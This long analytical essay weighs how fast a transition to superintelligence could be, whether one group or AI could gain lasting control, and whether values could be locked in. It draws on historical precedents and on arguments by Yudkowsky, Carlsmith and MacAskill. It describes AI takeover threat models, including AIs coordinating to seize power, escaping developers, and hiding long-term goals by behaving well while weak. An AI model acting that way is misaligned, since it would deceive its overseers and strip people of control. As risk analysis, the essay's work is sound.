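Famous inventions can look less decisive when examined closely. AI Impacts estimates that Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, a machine for removing seeds from cotton, was only 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend. American cotton production seems to have been growing just as fast before the machine as after it.

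The Industrial Revolution was decisive in that it changed how good the future was likely to be, but there was no single moment when anyone could have decided how it would go. People determined its course through many separate choices about factories, railways, schools and votes, and they could correct some of the early ones. For example, Parliament restricted child labour decades after the first cotton mills opened.

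Some writers expect AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, which would leave little time to correct mistakes. If people once took thirty years to pass a law against a harm, they would have three years at the slower speed and less than four months at the faster one. The transition could still consist of many decisions, but institutions working at their present speed would miss most of them.

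### The Spanish conquests

The Spanish conquests in the Americas are a better precedent for lasting control after a brief struggle. Kokotajlo, the *AI 2027* author, describes them in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, noting that he is not a historian. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, or 600 according to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. Two years later he held the capital of the Aztecs' empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured the emperor at their first meeting. Spain then ruled both regions for roughly three centuries.

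Kokotajlo concludes that a small group can sometimes take over a large society with only a moderate advantage. The Spaniards who conquered Mexico had steel, horses and guns, but guns were scarce and armoured men could still be killed. He doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training would have done the same. He guesses that the Spaniards also had more experience of conquest, and so were better at judging whom to befriend and whom to betray.

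The forces look much larger when we count their local allies. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, many of whom resented Aztec rule. Spaniards made up about 1% of his army at most. On one reading, this was mainly a revolt by the Aztecs' neighbours. But the Spaniards afterwards broke their treaties with those neighbours and came to rule them too, so a small minority of the army took nearly all of the power.

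The role of disease is harder to settle. Smallpox struck Mexico during the war, and in Peru it had killed the emperor and set off a civil war before Pizarro arrived. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, from the same textbook, gives smallpox as much weight in the fall of the Aztec capital as military resources and strategy. A commenter on Kokotajlo's article goes further and calls disease the main cause, pointing out that Europeans didn't conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to the same diseases, until the late nineteenth century.

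Kokotajlo first responded by limiting his conclusion to times of chaos, but withdrew the limit after reading three long histories. His best evidence is a third case, that of Afonso de Albuquerque, who by 1513 had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers and no help from plague, and his enemies sometimes had more cannon. His success shows that a small force could win without an epidemic, but because he wanted only ports, it doesn't show whether such a force could have taken an empire.

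Kokotajlo denies that he picked only the successes, and argues that the conquistadors had few failures. In one failure, Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four survived. A fair estimate of how often small forces win would need a list of all such expeditions, which Kokotajlo's article doesn't provide.

The limit he withdrew may matter less for AI in any case. A transition within a few years would itself be chaotic, with governments divided over what to do and many people losing their jobs. An ambitious group could find allies in those conditions without an epidemic.

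### What a lead is worth when everything speeds up

Some people expect a gradual takeoff to prevent any one group from taking control, because rivals would never be far behind. In 2019 Kokotajlo argued against this. He restates the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage:

1. Since the Industrial Revolution, a technological lead of 30 years has probably been enough to defeat everyone else.
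2. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between three years and about four months should be enough.
3. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology today.
4. One group might therefore start the takeoff with such a lead and keep it.

The second step relies on arithmetic. At normal speed, a company one year ahead has one year of ordinary progress that its rivals lack. If everyone moves ten times as fast and the company is still one year ahead, it has ten years of ordinary progress that they lack. In 1850 the world's best warships were wooden, and within about ten years steam-powered iron ships had made them obsolete, so ten years of progress can be enough to win a war at sea.

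Kokotajlo later concluded that the last step was mistaken, because a lead in calendar time tends to shrink as progress speeds up. Suppose a company has 100 ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals discover 100 ideas a year. The company is a year ahead. If AI makes everyone ten times as fast, the rivals need only about five weeks to find them. The company still leads by 100 ideas, but it would need 1,000 secret ideas to stay a full year ahead.

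If every company kept all its discoveries secret, the leading company's technological lead could grow as progress accelerated. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As both accelerate, the distance between them grows, though they stay three seconds apart. But if the leading company makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and takes the other 90% from public research, most of its acceleration comes from research its competitors can also use, and its lead in time shrinks dramatically.

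Leaks, copying and trade would narrow the lead further. Britain restricted the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but people smuggled out designs and expertise. Secrecy is also expensive, because a company that won't sell its best products earns less money for chips and staff than rivals that sell theirs.

These pressures may be weaker for AI. A commenter on Kokotajlo's review suggests that spying might not speed up as much as research does, so a company could make many more discoveries before anyone stole them. Kokotajlo agrees that this would help the leader but is unsure whether it would help enough. A comment on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that leaks would become rare once AIs had replaced the people who know the secrets. But a thief who copied a finished AI and had enough chips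 to run it would get most of the leader's progress at once.

Despite his correction, Kokotajlo still thinks a decisive lead is possible if progress is concentrated, for example if one company does 30% of the research that matters. He also points out that a company wouldn't have to fight the American government if it could control it through lobbying and other means, much as Pizarro ruled through a captive emperor. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a peaceful route, in which the country leading in AI grows until its economy is larger than all the others combined. The same forum commenter thinks even a small nation could do this with a head start of years, or perhaps months, as long as nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. Rivals who saw this coming would have strong reasons to attack or stop trading with it.

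### A technology that does its own research

None of these cases involved a technology that improves itself. The Industrial Revolution had some feedback, since steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, but people had to design every new engine. Atomic bombs contributed to the design of hydrogen bombs only through what physicists learned from them.

AI Impacts tried to allow for this difference in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which it wrote before finishing its count of jumps. It judged a jump in any given technology quite unlikely, then reviewed arguments that AI is different and found them "uncompelling, but not decisively so". Since then, AI has begun to speed up AI research, so METR's measurements are now a better guide to the speed of the transition than the history of bridges and ships.

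Nobody has comparable measurements of how long a leader in AI could keep control, so historical cases matter more for that question. But there are few such cases, and both sides were human in all of them. The Aztecs could learn how Spanish horses and guns worked, and Soviet physicists could understand an American bomb. With AI, the side that is behind might also be less able to understand what the leader is doing, and no earlier rivalry shows how quickly it could close that gap.

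## Whether there would be one point of no return or many decisions

People competing with one another during a transition to superintelligence might also have to keep control of the AI systems. Some researchers think humanity would get only one attempt at this. Others expect a long series of separate decisions, or a slow loss of human influence in which no AI ever tries to seize power.

If everything depends on one test, people should put most of their effort into passing it, but if there are many decisions, they also need institutions that can decide quickly and correct mistakes.

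### The argument for a single test

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into the time before AI could defeat humanity and the time after. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Weak AI systems could not take control of the world if they tried, so people survive their failures and can correct them.
2. If AI keeps improving, some system will eventually be able to take control if it tries.
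3. Developers can safely test their safety methods only on systems that are still too weak to do so.
4. The methods meet their real test with the first system that is strong enough. If they fail then, people don't get to try again.
5. The methods therefore have to work the first time it matters.

The system in step 4 would have a decisive strategic advantage over all of humanity, not just over a rival company or country.

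In 2026 Yudkowsky defended the argument with three historical examples. In one, the Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when engineers sent it a software update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could no longer receive commands, so engineers could not send a second update to repair the first. Some people hope to fix a superintelligence after launch if it is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with what people want. That plan would also fail if the fault affected the means of repair.

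NASA lost contact with another probe, the Mars Observer, in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that fuel vapours had leaked into its pipes during eleven months of flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics and chemistry almost perfectly and could test equipment in a vacuum chamber, but it couldn't reproduce eleven months of weightlessness on the ground.

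The Maginot Line, which France began building in 1929, would have stopped the German army of the First World War. The French command left a gap at the Ardennes forest because it expected an army to take at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through, which would give French troops time to move up. In 1940 the Germans came through faster than France could respond. The invasion was gradual in the sense that one unit followed another, but France had no time to learn from the first unit and rebuild its defences before the next arrived.

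All three examples are failures, so they can't show how often such projects fail. Engineers landed people on the Moon at the first attempt, after rehearsing most of the mission in less dangerous conditions. The German plan to attack through the Ardennes was also a single attempt, and it worked. A more thorough check of the update might have revealed the Viking error, and French war games had already suggested that an army could come through the Ardennes.

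Having only one attempt doesn't make failure likely. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who analysed the idea of a "first critical try" in 2024, points out that the first sip from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, because nobody could learn from the mistake if the water contained a deadly poison. But it almost never does. To show that a single test of AI safety is dangerous, the argument also needs the premise that safety methods which work on weak systems have a substantial chance of failing on strong ones.

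Yudkowsky supports that premise by arguing that lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they would steal a billion, because a thief who thinks ahead will return the ten. Likewise, an AI that understands its situation may behave well as long as misbehaving would gain it nothing. He adds that AI developers understand what happens inside their systems far less well than NASA's engineers understood conditions in space.

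### What failures of weaker systems can teach

Christiano and others answered an earlier version of the argument by saying that people will have plenty of failures to learn from before the critical one. For example, an AI might attempt deception before it is good at it, and developers could study what went wrong. Carlsmith adds that people might even catch an AI attempting a takeover that had no chance of success.

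Yudkowsky doesn't deny this, but he claims that people won't learn *enough*, so the disagreement is about degree. Suppose a safety method has 100 hidden flaws, and each flaw left uncorrected has a 10% chance of causing a disaster when AI becomes strong enough to take over. If experiments on weaker systems let developers fix 80 of the flaws, the chance of disaster is about 88%. Fixing 95 lowers it to 41%, and fixing 99 lowers it to 10%. Both sides can therefore agree that experiments are extremely useful and still disagree about whether anyone should go ahead and build AI that strong.

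If each new system is only slightly more able than the last, the first one that could take over will be much like one that couldn't, and developers will have studied its predecessor closely. That offers some reassurance, but a small change in ability can produce a large change in opportunity. A dishonest bank clerk has the same character after she is given the key to the vault, but her earlier record is weak evidence of what she will do with it. People will still have to move from the last harmless system to the first dangerous one, though the difference in ability may be small.

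The danger of the transition depends on how AI goes wrong. If bad training mostly produces systems that cheat on tasks or pursue confused goals, the faults will tend to show up early, and few will lead to a planned takeover. If it often produces systems with hidden long-term goals, good behaviour by weak systems is poor evidence that stronger ones will behave well. Tools that let developers read an AI's goals directly would help most in the second case, since they would expose the problem while people could still correct it.

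An AI attempting a takeover would also be doing so for the first time, without a full rehearsal, and could be wrong about whether its plan would work. This improves people's odds, but less than it may seem to, because people would have no second chance after a successful takeover, while after a failed one they could build another AI that might try again. They might not respond to a failed attempt firmly enough to prevent the next.

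### Four ways in which AI could be strong enough

Carlsmith ties the first critical try to the first time AI has a decisive strategic advantage over people. From then on, people are safe only if AI doesn't try to take over, because an attempt would no longer fail. He distinguishes four forms of this advantage by how many AIs would have to act and how closely they would have to coordinate.

| Advantage | How people would lose control | How they might prevent it |
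|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI tries to take over without help from other AIs | Keep the rest of the world strong compared with any single AI |
| Coordination | Several AIs agree to take over and act together | Depend less on AIs to restrain other AIs, and stop them from coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | Many AIs seek power within a short period, each for itself | Avoid reaching a state in which a sudden wave of attempts would succeed |
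| Long-term correlation | Many AIs seek power over a longer period, each for itself | Notice and correct each attempt before the next |

Carlsmith thinks people could avoid ever building an AI with a unilateral advantage, and should try to. Avoiding it would require power to stay widely distributed and defences to keep improving. That becomes difficult if one AI can rapidly improve or copy itself. This is one reason a fast intelligence explosion is more dangerous than a slow one.

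However, the best defence against one powerful AI may be other powerful AIs. A company may need AI to protect its network from an AI hacker, and a country may need AI weapons to deter an enemy that has them. The more such jobs AIs do, the more power they hold, until together they could defeat the people they protect. They might still be unable to agree to do so, because they might have no private way to communicate. People could also rely partly on tools that have no goals of their own, or on defences that take far fewer resources than attacks. Even so, Carlsmith expects that some group of AIs will eventually have a coordination advantage if development continues without restraint.

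Yudkowsky objects that relying on a balance between AIs doesn't turn one attempt into many, because if the balance fails, people lose control just as permanently. He also expects superintelligent rivals to be good enough at bargaining to find a deal that benefits all of them and leaves people out. He is right by definition on the first point, but the second is a prediction, and nobody has yet seen superintelligent AIs negotiate.

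Many AIs could try to seize power at around the same time even if people prevent them from coordinating. A war or a natural disaster could make seizing power more attractive to many of them at once. One AI's attempt could also prompt others, either because it had weakened people's defences or because the other AIs wanted a share of what it won. The time between attempts makes a large difference, because people may have dealt with one AI that escaped from its developers before another escapes six months later, but probably not if the second escapes within two days.

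An AI could have any of these advantages without people losing control. It could be able to take over and never do so, and people might later remove that ability by improving their defences, perhaps without learning that they had been in danger. Carlsmith notes that people won't necessarily know when the first critical try happens.

Nor would passing it once be enough. Each later system could also have the ability, and people would have to avoid disaster every time. Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on be the independent risks from successive systems, each below 1. The chance of getting through n of them is

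(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

As n grows without limit, this product stays above zero only if the sum of all the risks is finite. Suppose the first system carries a 10% risk. If the risk from the nth system is 10% divided by n, the sum grows without limit. The chance of having avoided disaster is about 47% after a thousand systems and keeps falling towards zero. If the risk is 10% divided by n², the chance of avoiding disaster forever is about 84%. Safety therefore has to keep improving quickly after the first success. An aligned superintelligence might make this possible by helping to secure its successors, in which case the first test would matter more than the others.

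People who expect gradual change can still expect the danger to come soon. Christiano has long argued that takeoff will be smoother than Yudkowsky expects, but Mowshowitz reports that in November 2026 Christiano thought AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. Mowshowitz thinks it unlikely but realistically possible that people will pass the point of no return during 2027.

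### A century of decisions in a few years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect a rapid succession of "grand challenges", developments that force people to make important decisions that are hard to reverse. They reject what they call the "all or nothing" view, in which people either fail to align superintelligence and permanently lose power, or succeed and use it to solve all their other problems.

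Their reason is how fast they expect technology to advance. They estimate that humanity's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the amount of intellectual work AI can do grows more than 500 times as fast. This barely affects the total while AI's share is small, but once AI's contribution rivals the human one, total research effort grows at nearly AI's pace. They think this will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. The estimate dates from March 2025 and, like the forecasts of AI progress, depends on how much physical experiments and construction slow research. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up much more than drug development.

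"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates rapid technological change by compressing the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. Physicists would discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first atomic bomb would explode about 200 days later. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been very different and much riskier.

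People would not think and act ten times as fast to match, so the effect would be like living through the last century at its real pace while being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

The decisions would cover much more than the control of AI. People would have to deal with new weapons, decide whether digital minds have rights, and settle who may use resources beyond Earth. They would also have to keep a small group from using AI to seize a country. Some decisions would concern benefits, such as how to share enormous new wealth. A mistake about one question needn't ruin the rest, and a world that handled digital minds badly could still have avoided a war.

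However, the decisions would affect one another. AI that helped voters and officials reason better would improve many later decisions, while a successful coup could spoil nearly all of them. An AI takeover would leave people no say in anything afterward. The single-test argument can therefore be right about AI takeover even if it is wrong about the transition as a whole.

### Which decisions can wait for superintelligence

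The all-or-nothing view implies that people needn't prepare separately for the challenges on this list. If superintelligence is misaligned, no other preparation will matter, and if it is aligned, it will handle these challenges better than people can today. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts this argument for some of them. Searching for new drugs by hand, for example, is a poor investment if AI will soon do it far better. Nanotechnology and methods of reshaping people's preferences would probably arrive late, when superintelligence could already help, so the paper argues that preparing for them now has limited value, beyond training a few experts.

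Other challenges would arrive before there was an aligned superintelligence to help with them. A group that already has power could use AI of intermediate ability to take over a country, well before any AI could do so alone. An aligned superintelligence built later might then work for that group. AI might also flood public debate with persuasive falsehoods before anyone had AI good enough to prevent it.

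The chance to prepare for a challenge sometimes comes well before the challenge does. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected new agreements on the use of outer space by about 2027, and the last major one has stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years. Treaties also take years to negotiate. Politicians and company directors usually stay in their posts for years, so the people in charge when the intelligence explosion begins may still be in charge when it ends.

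An agreement to share resources is another opportunity that closes early, because it depends on uncertainty about who will win. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of winning the race to superintelligence and taking everything, and a treaty would guarantee it 20% of the world's resources instead. If each country values resources by the square root of its share, the treaty is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, to this country, and the gamble is worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Its rival, with an 80% chance of winning, should also sign, because a guaranteed 80% is worth about 0.89 to it and the gamble is worth 0.8. Once one of them has won, it no longer has this reason to share. Making the treaty binding would be difficult, but MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that AI could help with that too.

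People could postpone some challenges instead of preparing for them. For example, governments could agree not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System until superintelligence had helped them work out how to govern space. People could also slow the intelligence explosion as a whole. One way MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest is to make faster progress on algorithms now, so that fewer easy improvements remain for AI to find later. Someone worried about a single test would dislike that idea because it brings the test closer.

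The number of decisions that fall to people alone depends on how long the middle of the transition lasts. If AI went from matching the best researchers to superintelligence in a month, few challenges could arise in between, and the all-or-nothing view would be roughly right. If it took three years, a national election or two and perhaps a war could happen in that time. Those events would help determine who ran the critical test and how much risk they would accept.

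### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control without any AI trying to take it. In 2025 Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues called this gradual disempowerment. They argued that governments, economies and cultures have served people partly because they could not function without them. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has to keep some of them content, and a company has to attract workers as well as customers. If AI does the work, governments and companies need people less.

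Each step in handing decisions to AI could be sensible and voluntary. Suppose a city lets AI handle planning applications because it is faster and makes fewer mistakes. Officials still review its decisions, but they overturn fewer every year, so the city stops replacing officials who retire. Neighbouring cities have to follow or lose business to it. Ten years later, nobody in the region knows enough about planning to challenge the AI's decisions, although no one voted to give it control.

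Gradual disempowerment differs from Carlsmith's long-term correlation, in which each AI seeks power in ways that people would object to if they noticed. It could happen even if every AI did exactly what its users asked, in which case testing individual systems for bad intentions would find nothing wrong. An October 2026 CBS News report, *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, quotes a researcher who calls gradual disempowerment "a civilization-scale problem".

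AI companies are already planning such a handover in their own research. According to *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both intend AI to do most of the work of developing better AI within about two years. People would mainly review the AIs' reports and the results of experiments the AIs had run. Piper argues that this necessarily means less human oversight as the systems become more powerful.

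Some people at the companies expect the handover to go much further. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) recounts a conversation with an employee of a leading AI company who saw no alternative to permanent rule by an AI, which he hoped would be benevolent. He would have preferred a different outcome, but he thought nobody could stop superintelligence now. Teslo writes that after three weeks in San Francisco she no longer found this attitude unusual. A few conversations can't show how common it is across the industry. But believing that AI rule is inevitable could help bring it about, because people who think a question is settled stop looking for chances to decide it.

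People could hand over work to AIs and still keep power. A passenger who can't fly a plane still chooses where to go, and voters might likewise keep setting goals for AIs that they don't understand. How serious gradual disempowerment is therefore depends on whether people could still change course when they disliked the result. That would be easiest if they could enforce their decisions through institutions, such as courts or armed forces, that didn't depend on those AIs. Competition discourages such safeguards, since a rival could save money by going without them.

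### Whether recursive self-improvement has a start date

In 2026 writers disagreed about whether recursive self-improvement had already begun. *Monday AI Radar 12*, a newsletter from February, announced that the intelligence explosion "has begun", because AI was meaningfully speeding up its own development. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, placed the decisive change in the future in *Import AI 455*, published in May. He wrote that people would "cross a Rubicon" if AI came to carry out AI research from end to end, and that what followed would be almost impossible to forecast.

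invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, argued in November that a crude version was already under way. Companies hire experts to turn their jobs into simulated tasks, such as arranging the purchase of a company, complete with documents, spreadsheets and a standard for success. AI learns by practising on thousands of these tasks. Now AI agents help to create the tasks as well, so existing AI speeds up the training of its successors, with people still involved throughout.

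The writers agree on most of the facts but use "recursive self-improvement" for different thresholds. If any substantial contribution by AI counts, it has already started. If AI has to supply most of the effort, it was about to start by late 2026, judging by METR's estimate for Anthropic. If AI has to do all of the research, it has not started yet. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also treats full recursive self-improvement as the last of several stages.

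Mowshowitz suggests a practical test: self-improvement has clearly begun in earnest when people are less and less involved in it, progress is speeding up, and everyone should expect it to keep speeding up through what would once have been many years of progress. The last condition is a forecast, so people could learn only later that the test had been met.

A company that automates its research one task at a time may never face a choice like Julius Caesar's at the Rubicon, the image Clark uses. Caesar crossed the river on a particular day, knowing that it meant civil war. The Industrial Revolution is a better comparison because it also had no single starting moment. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* uses it to describe the gradual view of takeoff.

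### How a gradual process can pass a point of no return

A process without a clear beginning can still become impossible to stop. Suppose people's influence over their government starts at 100 points and falls by 8 points a year as AI takes over more of its work. A reform could reverse the trend, but it takes three years to prepare and works only if people still have at least 50 points when it comes into force.

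Their influence falls to 50 points after six and a quarter years. To finish the reform by then, they have to begin it within three and a quarter years, at which point they still have 74 points. Nothing special happens on that day, and for the next three years people still have more than half of their original influence and may feel that they have plenty of time. They find out they passed the point of no return only when the reform is finished too late.

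In a faster transition, the last chance to start a reform could come before the decline begins. If influence fell by 80 points a year, it would reach 50 after seven and a half months. To finish by then, a reform that took three years would have to start more than two years before the decline. People who had prepared a six-month emergency procedure could wait until six weeks after the decline began.

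The example has a sharp line at 50 points, but the real world probably wouldn't have one. The chance of regaining control might fall from 90% to 80% to 70% over several years, with no one year mattering much more than another. In that case, the point of no return is only a name for the time when the chance became very small. But the chance could also drop suddenly if several kinds of human influence disappeared together, for example if a government stopped needing workers' taxes and human soldiers at about the same time. Most people would still experience such a change as gradual, even though much of the outcome had been decided within a year or two.

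Since people might not recognise the last safe moment, they could agree in advance to act at an earlier, more visible one. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose a trigger that marks the start of the intelligence explosion, such as when AI has automated half of the work of machine-learning researchers. They worry that otherwise each advance will look too modest to justify a response. But a trigger needs a measure that everyone accepts, and existing measures give different results. By Anthropic's own figures for August 2026, the company was about halfway to this example trigger if work that AI leads under human supervision counts, but had not started if only work that AI does alone counts.

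## Whether the outcome would last

Passing a point of no return would be a turning point for the long-term future only if the effects persisted.

A common objection to long-term planning is that the effects of what people do now will wash out over thousands of years, unless they cause or prevent extinction. MacAskill replies to it in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He looks for effects that meet three conditions:

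- Events could easily have gone another way.
- The effects would last, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime.
- They would predictably make the future better or worse.

This idea is broader than lock-in, because it doesn't require anything to stop changing. Suppose either the United States or China comes to dominate the world after building superintelligence. Its system of government might be unrecognisable a thousand years later, but the world could still be better or worse depending on which country had come to dominate.

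History seems to support the objection, since almost every regime and doctrine has changed or disappeared. MacAskill answers that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it drops into a slot. He thinks societies have kept changing because people who wanted to control the future died, could not choose their successors' values and had no institutions that would reliably carry out their wishes. Whatever they did build also had to survive inventions, disasters, rebellions and foreign rivals. Advanced AI could weaken all of these causes within a few years or decades.

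### Institutions that AI enforces

The most detailed argument for this comes from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) they argue that AI would make it technically possible to preserve a complex set of goals, and to run institutions that pursued those goals for millions of years or longer. Forethought retells the argument with a dominant power that wants to fix a constitution forever:

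1. The power trains an AI to understand the constitution and to aim at enforcing it.
2. It lets this AI govern, or makes all military and police AIs obey the constitution and refer disputes to it.
3. It stores copies of the AI in many places.
4. As the working AIs learn and change, it restarts the original to check that they still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. Two rival countries could use the same method to bind themselves to a treaty, if each could verify that the other's military AIs were loyal to the treaty. Verifying this would require reading an AI's goals from its internal workings, which nobody can yet do reliably.

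Storing several copies helps because the majority can be used to correct damaged ones. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of becoming corrupted between checks, the chance that most of three copies are corrupted is about 0.03%. With eleven copies, it is about one in two billion. But every copy would contain any mistakes in the original, so this method would also preserve a badly written constitution.

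An institution would have to be extraordinarily reliable to last a million years. With a 1% chance of collapse in each century, it would have only a 37% chance of surviving for 10,000 years. To have an even chance of lasting a million, its chance of collapse would have to be about one in 14,000 per century, and no human institution has come close to that.

Finnveden and his co-authors acknowledge that an AI might not store its goals separately from its knowledge. People's values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and new experiences can change them. Restarting the original AI only partly solves this problem. After thousands of years, the original might not understand the world well enough to judge whether its successors were still loyal. If it learned enough to judge them, its own values might change too.

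### Rulers, lifespans and designed minds

Competition forces countries and ideologies to change, and a world government or a single dominant country would face less of it. A world dictator could still choose to share power or reconsider his values. MacAskill thinks concentrated power makes this less likely, because a dictator never has to listen to anyone who disagrees with him. People who seize power are also more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic, so he expects the lasting effects to be especially bad.

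Death has so far limited how long rulers can impose their beliefs. Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but she died after five years as queen, and her successor, Elizabeth I, outlawed the Mass. MacAskill cites both queens as evidence that rulers try to entrench their beliefs, but Mary's death is also an example of how one death can undo the attempt. AI might remove this limit by helping scientists stop ageing, or by making it possible to run a copy of someone's mind on a computer. With that technology, Stalin could have lived on as software and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

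Rulers who accepted death could still pass on their values if they could design the next generation. Most new minds after the transition may be AIs, whose makers will choose their preferences. A dictator who designed his subjects would not need to watch them, because none of them would want to rebel.

People who design minds could also stop moral change, even in a society without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances mainly as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If morality improves in the same way, people who gave every new mind the prevailing opinions would end that improvement, perhaps without intending to.

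People might even edit their own minds. A believer could make himself unable to doubt his religion, and social pressure could push ordinary people to do the same with opinions their neighbours consider essential. Someone who edited himself to obey a teacher, and to keep wanting to obey, would have no motive to reverse the change.

### Who gets the stars

Even without a single ruler, the transition could have permanent effects if territory were much easier to defend than to attack. MacAskill thinks this might be true of star systems. Whoever first settled a star system could then hold it indefinitely, so the rule for allocating them would affect everything that came later. A first-come, first-served rule would favour whichever group was most powerful at the time, and an auction would favour the richest.

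This could happen soon after an intelligence explosion. MacAskill estimates that in minutes or hours, the sun produces enough energy to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and all the galaxies beyond it. Each spacecraft would carry an AI and tiny robots that could build an industrial base on arrival.

Earlier periods of strong defence, such as the age of castles, ended when someone invented a better way to attack. MacAskill replies that a civilisation will eventually have discovered nearly every possible technology, and that if defence still has the advantage then, no later invention will take it away. Nobody knows which side would have the advantage at that point, so the argument shows only that a permanent division of space is possible.

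### Extending power a few years at a time

A government could rule indefinitely even if it lacked the means to do so when it took power. Suppose it can be confident of lasting only ten years, but uses them to secure another twenty, and uses those to secure another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks people may already be able to reach it, since human-level AI could arrive before they lose the power they hold now.

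Whether the government lasts depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls. If the risk is 10% in the first ten years and stays at 10% in each later period, with each period twice as long as the last, the government has a 35% chance of lasting ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and no chance of lasting forever. If the risk instead halves from each period to the next, its chance of lasting forever is about 81%.

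The same process could preserve good institutions. MacAskill thinks America's founders may have shaped the very long-term future, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds their liberal ideas into institutions that AI enforces. In that case, the decisive choices would have come more than two centuries before the transition.

### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson criticised an earlier version of these ideas in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He argues that immortality is not enough to keep values stable. Nations, cities and clubs can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't die either, but people keep altering it, and it tends to stop working properly as the systems around it change.

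Immortality doesn't lead to a takeover either, because immortal beings could keep competing with one another. Hanson concludes that permanent control requires a power that keeps its values and imposes them everywhere. The only scenario he finds in the book that might produce such a power is Bostrom's, in which a single AI rapidly becomes more capable than everyone else combined, and he has long considered that unlikely. He adds that even a power that ruled Earth for ages would probably have to compete with alien civilisations in about a billion years.

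The first objection is weaker against the four-step method. A commenter on Hanson's review blames the decline of firms partly on founders leaving and on complacency. No city or company has ever been able to restart its founders, but an institution that could do so whenever doubts arose would avoid the problem of founders leaving. The comparison with software is stronger, because a constitution that nobody may alter could work less well as the world changed. An AI-run state could prevent some of those changes, but only if it had no serious rivals.

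Hanson's second objection applies best to world rule. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, supports it by arguing that slower progress would give rivals more time to compete for power and people more time to react. His reasons for expecting slower progress predate METR's evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. They rely partly on the history of computer chips, where each doubling eventually took about eighteen times as much research effort as it once had. His link between speed and rivalry is sound however fast progress turns out to be. But several of MacAskill's mechanisms don't need a single winner. Binding treaties, designed minds and settled star systems could each make a world of many powers hard to change.

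MacAskill would like humanity to delay irreversible choices, perhaps for centuries, while it works out what a good future would be, and to stop any one country from becoming too dominant. Hanson's most practical warning in reply is that a body strong enough to enforce this could itself become the permanent power that MacAskill fears.

### How much this century would settle

MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century. In the earlier example of two equally likely futures, worth 100 and 0, the variance was 2,500. A century could remove a third of that by moving the forecast from 50 to either 79 or 21. That would be an enormous effect for a single century, but most of the variance would remain for later ones.

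He thinks most of the reduction will come from something other than extinction or an AI takeover, so those two dangers together would account for less than a sixth of all the variance. He bases these figures on judgement rather than a model. He thinks human-level AI is likely this century, that it will probably cause an explosion of new technology, and that people in power will use that technology to stay in power. When he wrote the essay in August 2025, the forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was a 77% chance of human-level AI by 2045. Most of the forecasts from late 2026 put it much earlier, which strengthens his first claim but not his last.

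He thinks extinction matters less than many people would expect, because another civilisation might take humanity's place. If people died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. He also gives about even odds that aliens would settle this part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. With even odds for each, human extinction would leave the region empty only a quarter of the time. If the replacements were as good as human civilisation on average, preventing extinction would be worth about 75% less than if nothing could replace humanity.

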